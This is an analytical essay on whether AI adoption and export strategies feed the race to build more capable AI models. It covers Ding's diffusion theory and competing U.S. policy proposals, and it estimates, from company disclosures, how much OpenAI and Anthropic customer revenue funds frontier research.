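# Do AI Adoption and Export Strategies Fuel the Race to Build More Capable AI?

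## Adoption strategies, AGI strategies and the frontier race

An AI adoption strategy is a national plan to compete by getting artificial intelligence widely and productively used, at home or abroad. Many writers call it a diffusion strategy, after economists' term for the spread of a technology. An AGI strategy is a national plan to compete by being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Both ideas appear mostly in American arguments about how to compete with China.

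Advocates of adoption tend to present it as a way out of a costly and dangerous race. Their critics reply that adoption brings in the customers, money and data centres that advanced AI research depends on, so a country could give up the goal of AGI and its companies could still reach it just as fast. Whether the critics are right depends partly on how companies build and sell AI models.

### Training, serving and the AI stack

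The models behind products such as ChatGPT are very large files of numbers called weights, which are set by training. Engineers start with random weights and feed the model enormous quantities of text. The model predicts the next fragment of each passage, and software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a vast number of predictions, the model can write, translate and program. In further training, the model attempts tasks, human raters or automatic checkers score the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers also run many smaller experiments before a large training run, and many of these produce nothing useful.

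Training produces a file of weights, which the company copies onto chips in a data centre. When someone types a question, the chips use the weights to produce the answer one fragment at a time. Engineers call this serving, or inference. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, but the company pays for serving again with every question.

*Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026) defines compute as specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the energy systems that power them. Research compute goes to experiments and to training new models, and serving compute goes to running finished models for users.

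Someone who uses AI at work deals directly with only the top layer of the AI stack, the layers of products and services that make AI work. Suppose a hospital buys an application that drafts letters to patients. A software firm wrote the application, which sends each request to a model that another company trained. The model runs on chips from a firm such as Nvidia, in a data centre often owned by a cloud company that rents out computing power. The hospital also has to organise and protect its own data, so data and security count as layers too. A government that wants to sell AI abroad can promote one layer or the whole stack as a package, as the Trump administration's export programme does.

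The layers need not all come from one country. Perplexity, an American AI company, lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding pointed out in his ChinAI newsletter (*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*). Mixing is easiest with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. For example, a ministry can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips in its own building.

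The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time. In a frontier race, rivals speed up the development of more capable models because they fear being beaten to them. The frontier can also advance without that fear, for example when a company trains a better model because its customers will pay for one and nobody in government or on its board worries about China.

### Two ideas of winning

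Advocates of an AGI strategy define winning as building AGI first, because they expect that to determine what happens afterward. AI as good as the best human researchers could do AI research itself, and each version might build a better one. Before long, its owners could have systems far more capable than any human mind, which these advocates call superintelligence. Such systems could also come to outnumber people because software is easy to copy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). A country that had them might pull ahead economically and militarily and keep everyone else from catching up.

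Even a government that doubts that a short lead in AGI would be decisive has a reason to hurry, since it cannot be sure that its rival doubts it too. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety frighten another into taking the same steps. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. On this view, governments should spend on research compute, very large training runs and a small number of elite researchers, and focus foreign policy on keeping advanced chips away from rivals. They should also move quickly, because a lead of months might be decisive.

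Advocates of adoption judge success by how much more factories, hospitals, ministries and armies accomplish with AI, and by how many other countries build on their own country's chips, cloud services and models. They see no single moment at which anyone wins. At home, the money goes to training workers, buying AI for government, cleaning up records and helping small firms fit software into their work. Abroad, it goes to financing projects. Masoud wants the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation, the American government's development bank, to pay for data centres and cloud systems in places that commercial providers consider too risky. Advocates of adoption care about speed, especially where an early supplier is hard to dislodge, but they think in years or decades, and a model some months behind the best worries them little if people use it well.

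Masoud separates two guesses behind much of the disagreement, one about how fast AI will improve and one about how easily others can copy an advance. If copying is easy, even fast progress gives the leader only a temporary advantage, and the gains go to whoever uses AI best. If copying is hard, control over chips and large data centres stays valuable for longer. Masoud expects some abilities to become cheap and common while others remain available only to those with enough compute.

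### Ding's diffusion theory

Ding makes the best-developed case for adoption. It began as a theory of economic history in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, the few inventions, such as electricity and the computer, that are useful in almost every trade, raise a nation's productivity only after many industries have taken them up. The country that spreads them fastest and most widely therefore gains most, whoever invented them. He thinks what he calls the leading-sector model gets the mechanism wrong for these technologies. In that model, as summarised by the technology publisher O'Reilly, new technologies create fast-growing industries such as steel or semiconductors, and the country that dominates invention in those industries collects the profits and rises.

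Ding's example from 1870 to 1914 is machine tools, which cut and shape metal precisely enough for factories to make interchangeable parts. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, an essay adapted from the book, Ding (2024) writes that the United States did not make the most sophisticated machinery of the period. It still overtook Britain in productivity because American manufacturers used machine tools in almost every branch of industry. By 1907 the average American factory worker had over twice as much machine power as a British or German one.

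Ding credits land-grant colleges and technical institutes, which trained large numbers of competent mechanical engineers, and common screw-thread standards, which let a part from one workshop fit a machine from another. Most histories of invention overlook these institutions. He calls them skill infrastructure, and in the book he says it is "ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter." The 1907 figure shows that American workers had far more machinery, but it cannot show on its own that colleges and standards were the cause, because high wages and a large home market also gave American factories good reasons to mechanise.

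O'Reilly also explains why diffusion is slow, drawing on the economic historian Paul David. When factories first electrified, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept driving the same shafts and belts. Productivity hardly rose. The gains came decades later, after a new generation had redesigned the factory floor around many small motors, each driving its own machine. This took so long because owners had to learn how to reorganise the work, one plant at a time, even though the motors themselves were quick to buy.

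Ding expects AI to follow the same course. The strongest objection is that AI may speed up its own development in a way that electric motors did not, which would make the past a poor guide. A reader raised this under Ding's spring 2026 newsletter, complaining that he had dismissed the possibility apart from one sentence. Ding had offered a small piece of evidence for his view, an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent their Fridays cleaning up sloppy AI output, and they had to switch from writing code to designing the conditions in which AI agents could write it. Ding reasons that if three specialists at OpenAI needed that much adjustment, a whole economy or army will need much more.

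This is a fair point about how long organisations take to use a new ability, but it does not show how quickly the abilities themselves will improve. Ding also mocks forecasts of transformative AI that keep slipping. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, named 2026 or 2027, and in May 2026 the company published scenarios for 2028. But a forecast that slips by a year or so is still for the near future, and the slip hardly supports a timetable of decades.

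### Proposals for the United States

Ding drew policy recommendations from this history in *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, published by the American research institute RAND in September 2025. He says the prevailing view in national security circles is that countries are in a sprint to a clear finish line, which the first to produce a distinct AGI capability will cross, and that the next few years will decide the winner. He thinks the real contest is a marathon of diffusion, and he spends most of the paper on how the government should carry out a national diffusion strategy. A year earlier, in *The Innovation Fallacy*, he had called for four measures, none of which would fund a training run: more support for community colleges that train workers to use AI, full delivery of the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act (the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories and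 research), applied technology centres where firms can test equipment, and field services that send specialists to small manufacturers. Ding does not oppose research spending, which he says helps adoption indirectly, but he objects that governments turn to it regardless of the technology.

A later RAND publication, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), describes the competition as both a sprint to the most advanced systems and a marathon to accumulate net benefits, by which Jackson means the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

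In the same week as Ding's RAND paper, *Foreign Affairs* published *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025) by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They argue that nobody can plan a race to AGI because researchers do not agree on what would count as reaching it. Part of their case rests on weaknesses of 2025 models, such as shallow reasoning and poor long-term memory, and rapid improvement since then has weakened that part. They also argue that however good models get, their effects will depend on adoption, which they say was going badly. They cite industry surveys in which 88 percent of companies' AI pilot projects never reached production.

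Horowitz and Kahn want the government to adopt AI first. They call for it to train public employees of every kind to use AI, modernise its computers and data, and spend billions of dollars on procurement, above all at the Pentagon. A government that used AI successfully would show companies how to do the same, and would also be a large customer. Horowitz and Kahn also ask for more support for the National AI Research Resource, which gives university researchers access to computing power they could not otherwise afford.

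Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience of American business in China, goes further in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society paper that draws on data from April 2026. He disputes the idea that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a permanent lead. He argues that no single AI threshold confers such power and that rivals copy quickly; even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He thinks Washington is running an arms race, which works by secrecy and denial, when the contest that will matter is a platform race, won by whoever supplies the models, cloud services and tools that other people build on.

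Graylin would limit export controls to military uses, weapons of mass destruction and similar threats, replace the arms-race mentality with something closer to the space race and its civilian spin-offs, and open talks with China on AI safety. He would have both countries focus on diffusion now and pursue superintelligence together later, once they better understand how to manage the risks.

These writers recommend competing on AI adoption but disagree about who is ahead. Ding thinks the United States is, and notes that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (Henry and Shattuck, 2025) reports that participants at a University of Pennsylvania conference in October 2025 thought China was ahead, citing higher public trust in AI and top-down pressure on ministries and industry to adopt it.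 If China is ahead, an American adoption strategy would have to push harder.

### What happens to the frontier

All of these proposals would move AGI out of the centre of policy, but their advocates differ on what this would mean for frontier development. Graylin writes that his approach would spare the United States the excessive investment of its present course and some of the safety risks, which assumes that the frontier effort would shrink. Horowitz and Kahn concede that some of the policies they favour would speed up frontier development, since public money for research and the power supply keeps America ahead in AI today and also brings more advanced systems sooner. At the Pennsylvania conference, participants who thought the AGI race a distraction suggested tracking more concrete quantities instead. One was the amount of computation a country devotes to training each month, a measure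 that would also be sensible for comparing countries in a frontier race.

A strategy can avoid the term AGI and still focus on frontier AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 never uses the term, and a commentator at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed the omission in *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025). But Horowitz and Kahn observe that the plan still emphasises frontier AI and new infrastructure. It also likens the AI contest to the space race, a comparison that contributors to the legal site Lawfare criticise for implying a finish line.

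In Ding's account, the Americans who filled their factories with machine tools did not make the most advanced machinery. His history is therefore evidence of how adoption affected the adopters, but not much evidence of how it affected the inventors. In AI, the United States has both, and its adopters pay American companies that are also trying to build more capable models.

If a country drops the AGI goal but pushes adoption hard, whether frontier development slows, continues or speeds up can depend on the comparison. A country that cancelled a Manhattan Project for AGI and spent the money on community colleges might well develop frontier models more slowly than it would have with the project, but still faster than if it had funded neither.

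## The argument that adoption feeds the frontier race

Advocates who present adoption as an alternative to racing may mean that the two strategies have separate goals, use separate resources, or give companies separate incentives. A critic can accept the claim about goals and still reject the claims about resources and incentives.

It is easiest to show that adoption and the frontier race have separate goals, because a government chooses its own. The marathon that Ding recommended in his RAND paper has a different goal from a sprint to AGI. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers also aim to use AI across manufacturing, health care and government services, and are not trying to reach AGI. Graylin contrasts the sums that Washington and Silicon Valley pour into AGI with Chinese companies' mass deployment of "good enough" AI. He treats these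 as competing uses of a nation's resources, so that more of one can mean less of the other.

Suppose a ministry buys an AI assistant to shorten the queue for passports. The ministry has no interest in AGI, but its fee goes to a company that spends part of its income on training the next model. When the contract comes up for renewal, the ministry will pick whichever assistant makes the fewest mistakes. The purchase therefore gives a frontier company both money and a reason to improve its model. Spending the same sum on teaching clerks to use software they already had would have given it much less of either.

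### The premises

The objection to adoption strategies has five premises:

1. A policy that spreads AI raises the revenue of AI companies.
2. That revenue, and the investment it attracts, pays for research compute.
3. Companies can also train models in the data centres they build to serve users.
4. Companies that compete for customers earn more with stronger models, so they build stronger models.
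5. Rival companies and governments see this progress and speed up in response.

If these hold, an adoption strategy speeds up the frontier race even when the government behind it does not care about AGI.

The argument can hold even if some of its premises are false. If data centres built for users were useless for training, companies could still spend their revenue on other data centres. If customers were content with weak models, revenue could still pay for research that companies wanted to do anyway. If rivals did not respond, the frontier would still move faster, but nobody would be racing in the sense of fearing defeat.

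### Where the premises come from

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Its parts come from company statements, supporters of AI exports and critics of the companies.

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer describes a cycle in which compute makes better research possible, research produces stronger models, and stronger models bring in more users (Friar, 2026). "Adoption drives revenue," she writes, "and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." OpenAI therefore treats adoption as a way to fund frontier development, and Friar names practical adoption as the company's priority for 2026.

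Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says American labs can afford frontier development because they have a colossal capital advantage from revenue and financing, and that Chinese labs lack the money to match it. It also calls model capability a primary driver of adoption at home and abroad, which supports the premise about customers. Anthropic wants faster adoption in democracies and a lead of 12 to 24 months at the frontier, so it regards the connection between adoption and frontier development as an advantage.

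These companies have an interest in describing their business this way because investors like to hear that each sale leads to more growth. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public when Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) examined the industry in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*. The companies' statements are good evidence of what they intend to do with revenue, but weak evidence of how much extra research a given sale produces.

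Dean Ball, the main staff author of the Trump administration's executive order on AI exports, has described the same dependence. In a passage quoted in Willison (2026), he objected to government limits on who could use new models. He wrote that companies recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He added that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve 100 approved companies. If he is right, the more foreign customers companies can reach, the stronger the case for building at the present scale.

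Some export projects directly tie AI adoption abroad to investment in American computing capacity. OpenAI (2025) offers to help partner countries build data centres at home and expects them to invest in expanding Stargate, its own infrastructure project, "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a deal that combines Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites with a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The cluster would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

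Critics have made the argument on a smaller scale. *Cancelling GPT subscription*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024 after several safety researchers left OpenAI, urged readers to stop paying for ChatGPT because their money helped a company that was pursuing AGI. Anthony Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* that AI companies do not expect individuals to pay thousands of dollars a year for productivity tools, but do expect businesses to pay that much to replace a worker's labour. That expectation gives the companies a reason to build systems that can do whole jobs.

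Anthropic says that companies in a neck-and-neck contest would feel pressure to release models faster and with less testing. RAND has published a model of the race to AGI in which incentives favour acceleration until countries create ways to coordinate. This is weaker support than it first appears for the premise that rivals would respond by speeding up, because if they already have reason to go as fast as they can, a little more American revenue may not make them go faster.

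### Money and pressure

Adoption could affect the frontier by giving companies more money to spend on research and stronger reasons to do it. Either effect can occur without the other. Google and Meta earn huge sums outside AI, as Gertz and Kilcrease note, so a new AI customer adds little to what they can spend on research, but the fear of losing customers can still push them to release better models. A company with a ten-year monopoly on supplying one government would have money for research but little pressure to do it.

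The pressure comes largely from how quickly models lose their value. Gertz and Kilcrease write that a leading closed model, one with private weights, usually faces a stronger closed competitor and a comparable free open-weight model within months. A company that stopped training new models would soon have little to sell at a good price. More customers increase what a company can earn by being ahead during those months.

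Customers can also want things other than raw capability. Large businesses and governments are cautious buyers, and Gertz and Kilcrease think this could lead AI companies to compete on reliability and on how well people understand what a model is doing. Adoption would then partly redirect research instead of simply accelerating it.

*Finance and AI Timelines* goes further and predicts that commercial pressure will slow the frontier. It argues that when investors begin to insist on profits, companies will have to move money and talented staff from the race to AGI into products that sell. This is plausible for a shopping assistant or an advertising system, but the argument is weak for coding agents. As Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out, coding agents are a large source of revenue and are also speeding up AI research. An engineer who improves a coding agent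 for paying customers also improves the tool that the company's own researchers use.

### A formula for the money channel

The pressure channel is hard to put into numbers, but the money channel has a simple structure:

ΔF = α·λ·(ρ + κ)·ΔS − δ

The symbols mean the following:

- ΔF is the extra frontier research spending that the policy causes, compared with what companies would have spent without it.
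- ΔS is the value of the sales that people credit to the policy.
- α (alpha) is the share of those sales that is additional, meaning that they would not have happened without the policy.
- λ (lambda) is the share of the additional sales that reaches firms that build frontier models.
- ρ (rho) is the frontier research spending that each dollar reaching those firms brings.
- κ (kappa) is the outside capital for frontier research that each of those dollars brings.
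- δ (delta) is the frontier research that the policy crowds out, because chips or money go to users instead.

α can be much lower than official announcements suggest. A government may announce a data-centre deal that the companies had already agreed on. In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht supports export promotion but says it adds value only by enabling deals that would not otherwise happen. He expects much of it to bring forward deals that foreign governments would have made later, once they understood what they needed. A sale that moves from 2029 to 2027 is additional in 2027, but the policy adds only two years of revenue over the whole period.

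A sale can also be wholly additional and bypass the frontier companies. If a country buys Nvidia chips and uses them to run a Chinese open-weight model, no American model developer earns anything, so λ is close to zero for that sale. This can easily happen because AI chips are general-purpose hardware and the seller cannot control what runs on them, as AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) explains. Ball has acknowledged the risk that American-financed data centres abroad will run Chinese models. Such a sale may even reduce American research, a loss that belongs in δ, because the country's order competes with American labs for scarce chips.

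This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms combine. A government credits its export programme with $10 billion of sales in a year. Half would have happened anyway, so α is 0.5 and $5 billion is additional. Of that, 30 percent reaches frontier companies, so λ is 0.3 and they receive $1.5 billion. Each of those dollars leads to 35 cents of frontier research spending (ρ = 0.35) and attracts another 20 cents of outside capital for the same purpose (κ = 0.2), for a total of $825 million. If the programme also crowds out $200 million of research (δ), the net increase is $625 million.

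In this example, the programme adds about 6 cents of frontier research for each dollar credited to it. The pass-through, which counts only sales that are really extra, is 12.5 cents per dollar. Both figures are well below the 55 cents from adding ρ and κ without further adjustment.

The first term is proportional to both α and λ. If the programme sold mostly chips and λ were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the first term would fall to about $138 million. With the same $200 million crowded out, spending on frontier research would fall by roughly $60 million. So an export programme could in principle slow its own country's frontier companies, even with impressive sales.

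None of these inputs is easy to measure. Company accounts give rough clues to ρ, and financing deals to κ. The values of α and λ depend on what the programme sells, and δ depends on how easily companies can move chips between research and users.

The formula also leaves out the pressure channel, and because it tracks money, it misses chips that go straight to a rival's laboratory. Those chips can matter a good deal in a race. AI Frontiers counts 103 Chinese AI models released in 2024, and developers trained 100 of them on American hardware.

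### Average and marginal effects

An easy mistake in using the formula is to take ρ from a company's annual accounts, which show the average share of revenue spent on research, not the share of additional revenue. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has $20 billion of revenue and spends $12 billion on frontier research, an average ratio of 0.6. Another $1 billion of sales would not necessarily add $600 million of research. Serving the new customers might take half the money. If the company has already reserved every chip it can get for the year, it may use the other $500 million to borrow less, and research does not change. If it had been delaying a training run for lack of cash, it may spend all $500 million on that run.

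ρ and κ are both marginal effects, meaning the effects of one more dollar. The average ratio of research spending to revenue, however, can exceed one. A young company that takes in $5 billion and spends $8 billion on research has a ratio of 1.6, because investors cover the gap. Using 1.6 as ρ and then adding κ would count the investors' money twice.

According to Friar, OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. That is an average of about $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt in each year, but it doesn't follow that every additional $10 billion from customers produces another gigawatt. Friar says that more compute would have brought in more customers and revenue sooner, so part of the relationship runs in the opposite direction. Investors' enthusiasm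 could also have raised both. And because the gigawatts include capacity for serving users, even a causal estimate from these figures would be too high for research compute.

Timing widens the gap between the average and marginal effects of sales on research spending. Friar says that companies must commit to compute years in advance, so last year's expectations largely determine this year's research spending. A surprise sale today may have little effect until the company next negotiates for capacity. But a sale that makes future demand look more certain could help the company secure a much larger contract.

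One reply to *Cancelling GPT subscription* shows the same problem from the customer's side. *Cancelling GPT subscription* treats a subscription as $20 a month for OpenAI. The reply treats it as a small increase in the company's real and perceived ability to earn money, equal to one divided by the number of subscribers. This rightly draws attention to investors, and hence to κ, but it assumes that their confidence rises by the same amount with each subscriber, which is another average. Investors may hardly notice the ten-millionth subscriber but care a great deal about whether large companies renew their contracts.

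Some of the investment would also arrive without customers. In 2019 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had no plans to make revenue and no idea how it might, yet investors went on to finance it. The race can therefore start without adoption. The objection is only that adoption makes it faster, so κ should include only the capital that additional sales bring in.

### A country that uses only two-year-old models

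Adopting AI is distinct from buying frontier products. A country could, for example, spread AI through every school, hospital and small business but allow only models that are at least two years old. It could train its workers, clean up its records and redesign its offices around the technology.

Such a country could get many of the benefits Ding describes, because in his account most of the work is reorganisation. It would send very little money to frontier research. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, notes that any fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheap. Graylin reports that small models in the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, perform about as well as the previous year's frontier models and can run on an iPhone. A hospital could do much of its drafting with a free model on its own machines, and λ would be close to zero.

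The pressure would fall too. A company that released a stronger model could not sell it in this country for two years, and by then free alternatives would probably have caught up. The remaining link would be hardware and cloud services. If the country rented its computers from Google, some of the money would go to a company that trains frontier models. If it bought new chips, it might take some that a frontier lab wanted.

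Adoption fuels the frontier race mainly when customers pay frontier companies for their newest models, or when investors expect that they will. Existing adoption strategies do not include a two-year delay, however, and a country that had one would be using models from late 2024 in late 2026. Those models could draft letters well enough but could not do much of the programming that companies now give to agents.

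How much the delay matters depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes earlier work by the same researchers on what they call meek models, which developers train on a constant budget while frontier budgets grow exponentially. On tasks where performance has a ceiling, the frontier model gets near it first, but the meek model eventually performs almost as well. Transcribing a doctor's notes is probably such a task. Two years after a model does it almost perfectly, the country in the thought experiment has almost perfect transcription too.

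Cyber defence is different because it gets harder as attackers' tools improve. The country would be defending its networks with models two years older than those its attackers might use. It would have a strong reason to make an exception for security and buy newer models from frontier companies.

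## How much customer revenue goes into frontier research

When a hospital or ministry pays a frontier company for its newest model, part of the payment covers the cost of serving that customer. The value of ρ, the frontier research spending that each customer dollar brings, depends on what the company does with the rest. The best evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose business is almost entirely AI. Google's and Meta's laboratories are part of much larger companies, so their spending is hard to isolate.

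### OpenAI's account of the cycle

Friar describes a cycle in which customers' payments buy more compute and research, and she supports this account with figures from 2023 to 2025. Over that period, OpenAI's computing capacity grew roughly 9.5 times, to about 1.9 gigawatts. Its annualised revenue (revenue from a short recent period, scaled up to a full year) grew about 10 times, to more than $20 billion.

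These figures cannot show that revenue paid for the compute, because they would look the same if investors had paid for every chip. Any two quantities that triple every year will look closely related, and three yearly figures are too few to show which changed first.

The close match also depends on measuring capacity in electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, measures it in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. That is about a 17-fold rise, compared with a 10-fold rise in revenue. Capacity grows faster by this measure because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity.

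Friar's description of how OpenAI signs contracts is better evidence that sales growth leads to more compute than her figures are. She says OpenAI commits capital in stages, as signs of real demand arrive, so that it can expand quickly when sales are growing without tying up money too far ahead. If that is how the company works, higher sales lead to more compute, with a delay. But a chief financial officer who wants investors to trust her spending plans would describe them this way whether or not the description were accurate.

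### How OpenAI divides its compute

According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on serving, and $1 billion on other research compute in 2024. OpenAI spread the last cost over several years in its accounts, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it, which gives about $5 billion for research compute. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $3.7 billion, so it spent roughly $1.35 on research compute for every dollar that customers paid. Without the doubling, research compute would be $4 billion, still more than revenue.

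These numbers come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. They also leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

By 2025 the compute split had moved towards users, and Epoch puts it at roughly half research and half serving. Epoch also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, with about $8 billion for research. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's audited 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion, a figure that the journalist Ed Zitron first made public and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI therefore spent about 64 cents on research compute per dollar of revenue, less than half the 2024 ratio. This estimate is rough because both the split and the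 budget are round numbers.

If OpenAI's power was split in the same shares as its compute spending, its research capacity roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025, while its serving capacity grew about sixfold. Research took about 74 percent of compute spending in 2024, or about 0.44 of Friar's 0.6 gigawatts, and half in 2025, or 0.95 of 1.9 gigawatts. The estimate is crude because Friar says that OpenAI trains on premium hardware and serves much of its high-volume work on cheaper machines, so a dollar does not buy the same power in both uses. But it suggests that most of the chips OpenAI added as its sales rose went to answering users, and that research capacity grew more slowly than revenue.

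### What research compute pays for

Press reports of a model's training cost usually refer to the final training run, which produces the released weights. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that these runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million of $5 billion. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest went to trial runs of various sizes, generating artificial training data, testing ideas the companies dropped, and models they never released.

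The OpenAI figure is a rough estimate. For GPT-4.5, the largest model of the period, Epoch assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. These ranges imply a compute cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure would leave most of the $5 billion for other work.

Because so much of the research money goes to experiments, a frontier company can use extra revenue at almost any time. A company that runs thousands of experiments can spend a few million dollars from a new customer on a few more whenever it has the chips, without waiting for its next big training run. An estimate of adoption's contribution to frontier research that counts only the cost of a famous training run misses about nine-tenths of the research spending.

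### Anthropic's share-offering documents

Anthropic's figures are newer and more detailed. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must give American regulators before it sells shares to the public. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the first half of 2025 it had revenue of $1.163 billion and spent $2.334 billion on compute and infrastructure.

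Anthropic spent most of its compute money in the first half of 2026 on research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate from the filing that less than a third went to serving customers. If the rest of the $8.945 billion total went to research, Anthropic spent at least $5.96 billion on it, or 37 cents per dollar of revenue. If serving customers took only a quarter of the total, the figure would be 41 cents. Some of the rest may have gone to other uses, which would lower these figures, but research took more than half of the total, so it received at least 27 cents per dollar of revenue.

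Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and spent $4.1 billion on research compute, or 91 cents for each dollar from customers. It estimated that Anthropic spent another $2.7 billion on serving its models. Epoch took these numbers from reports in The Information, a technology news site, and called them somewhat speculative. It calculated the serving cost from a reported gross margin of 40 percent, so the $2.7 billion may include costs other than chips.

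Later disclosures support Epoch's total for compute. Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. About $2.05 billion of that was in the third quarter. A fourth quarter of about $2.4 billion would fit the trend and bring the year to Epoch's total of $6.8 billion. These figures do not confirm how Epoch divided the total between research and customers.

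| Company and period | Revenue | Research compute | Serving compute | Research compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7bn | about $5bn | $1.8bn | about $1.35 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5bn | about $4.1bn | about $2.7bn | about $0.91 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | about $8bn | about $8bn | about $0.64 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3bn | about $6bn or more | under $3bn | about $0.37 or more |

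### Why the ratio fell at Anthropic

Anthropic's research compute cost about three times as much in the first half of 2026 as in an average half-year of 2025. Revenue was about seven times as high, so the ratio of research compute cost to revenue fell by more than half.

Sales grew this fast largely because programmers and businesses took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude Cowork, which does the same for office work (Parekh 2026, *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing). Serving costs also fell relative to sales, from 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025, on Epoch's figures, to less than 18 cents in the first half of 2026, though the two estimates may not count the same things.

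Anthropic's research spending could not grow as quickly as its sales because it had to reserve chips well in advance. It arranged much of its compute for early 2026 at a time when its sales were a fraction of what they became. A company preparing to sell shares also has a reason to show a profit. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported an operating profit of $974 million, its only one in the six quarters that the filing covers.

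Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 fit the view that it was short of chips. Revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent, but spending on compute and infrastructure rose about 78 percent, to $9.863 billion. Total compute spending per dollar of revenue, which had fallen from $2.51 in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, rose to 58 cents. Sacra reports that Anthropic attributed the fall in its margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. The company was paying a premium for chips it could not get on ordinary terms, so some of the extra spending went to higher prices, and research grew by less than the dollar figures suggest.

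Spending therefore does not follow revenue from quarter to quarter, but the two could still be strongly linked over a year or two.

Anthropic also has strong reasons to put money back into research. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) notes that more than 80 percent of the company's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the core of the business plan is AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in July 2026 that Anthropic would use its margins to invest further in new models.

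### Did investors pay for it?

Sceptics can object that customer revenue cannot be what drives frontier research, because the research came first and investors funded it. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that in 2023 Anthropic had revenue of $41 million and spent $433 million on compute, so revenue could have covered less than a tenth of that spending.

The objection still had force in 2025. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 12-fold that year to $4.6 billion, while its operating loss exceeded $8 billion. Customers therefore paid at most about 36 percent of the company's operating costs. OpenAI's customers paid about 38 percent of its costs, with $13.07 billion of revenue against $34 billion of costs. Investors and lenders covered the rest at both companies.

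Anthropic's position changed in 2026, when its first-half revenue covered about 96 percent of its operating costs, including research. The share was about the same over the first nine months, when Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts for 2026, and its revenue may cover a smaller share of its costs.

AI companies now spend so much that investors would find it hard to go back to covering all their costs. You reports that compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, with Anthropic's reaching an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing at that pace and it had no income from customers, its cash and short-term investments of about $130 billion would run out in about 15 months.

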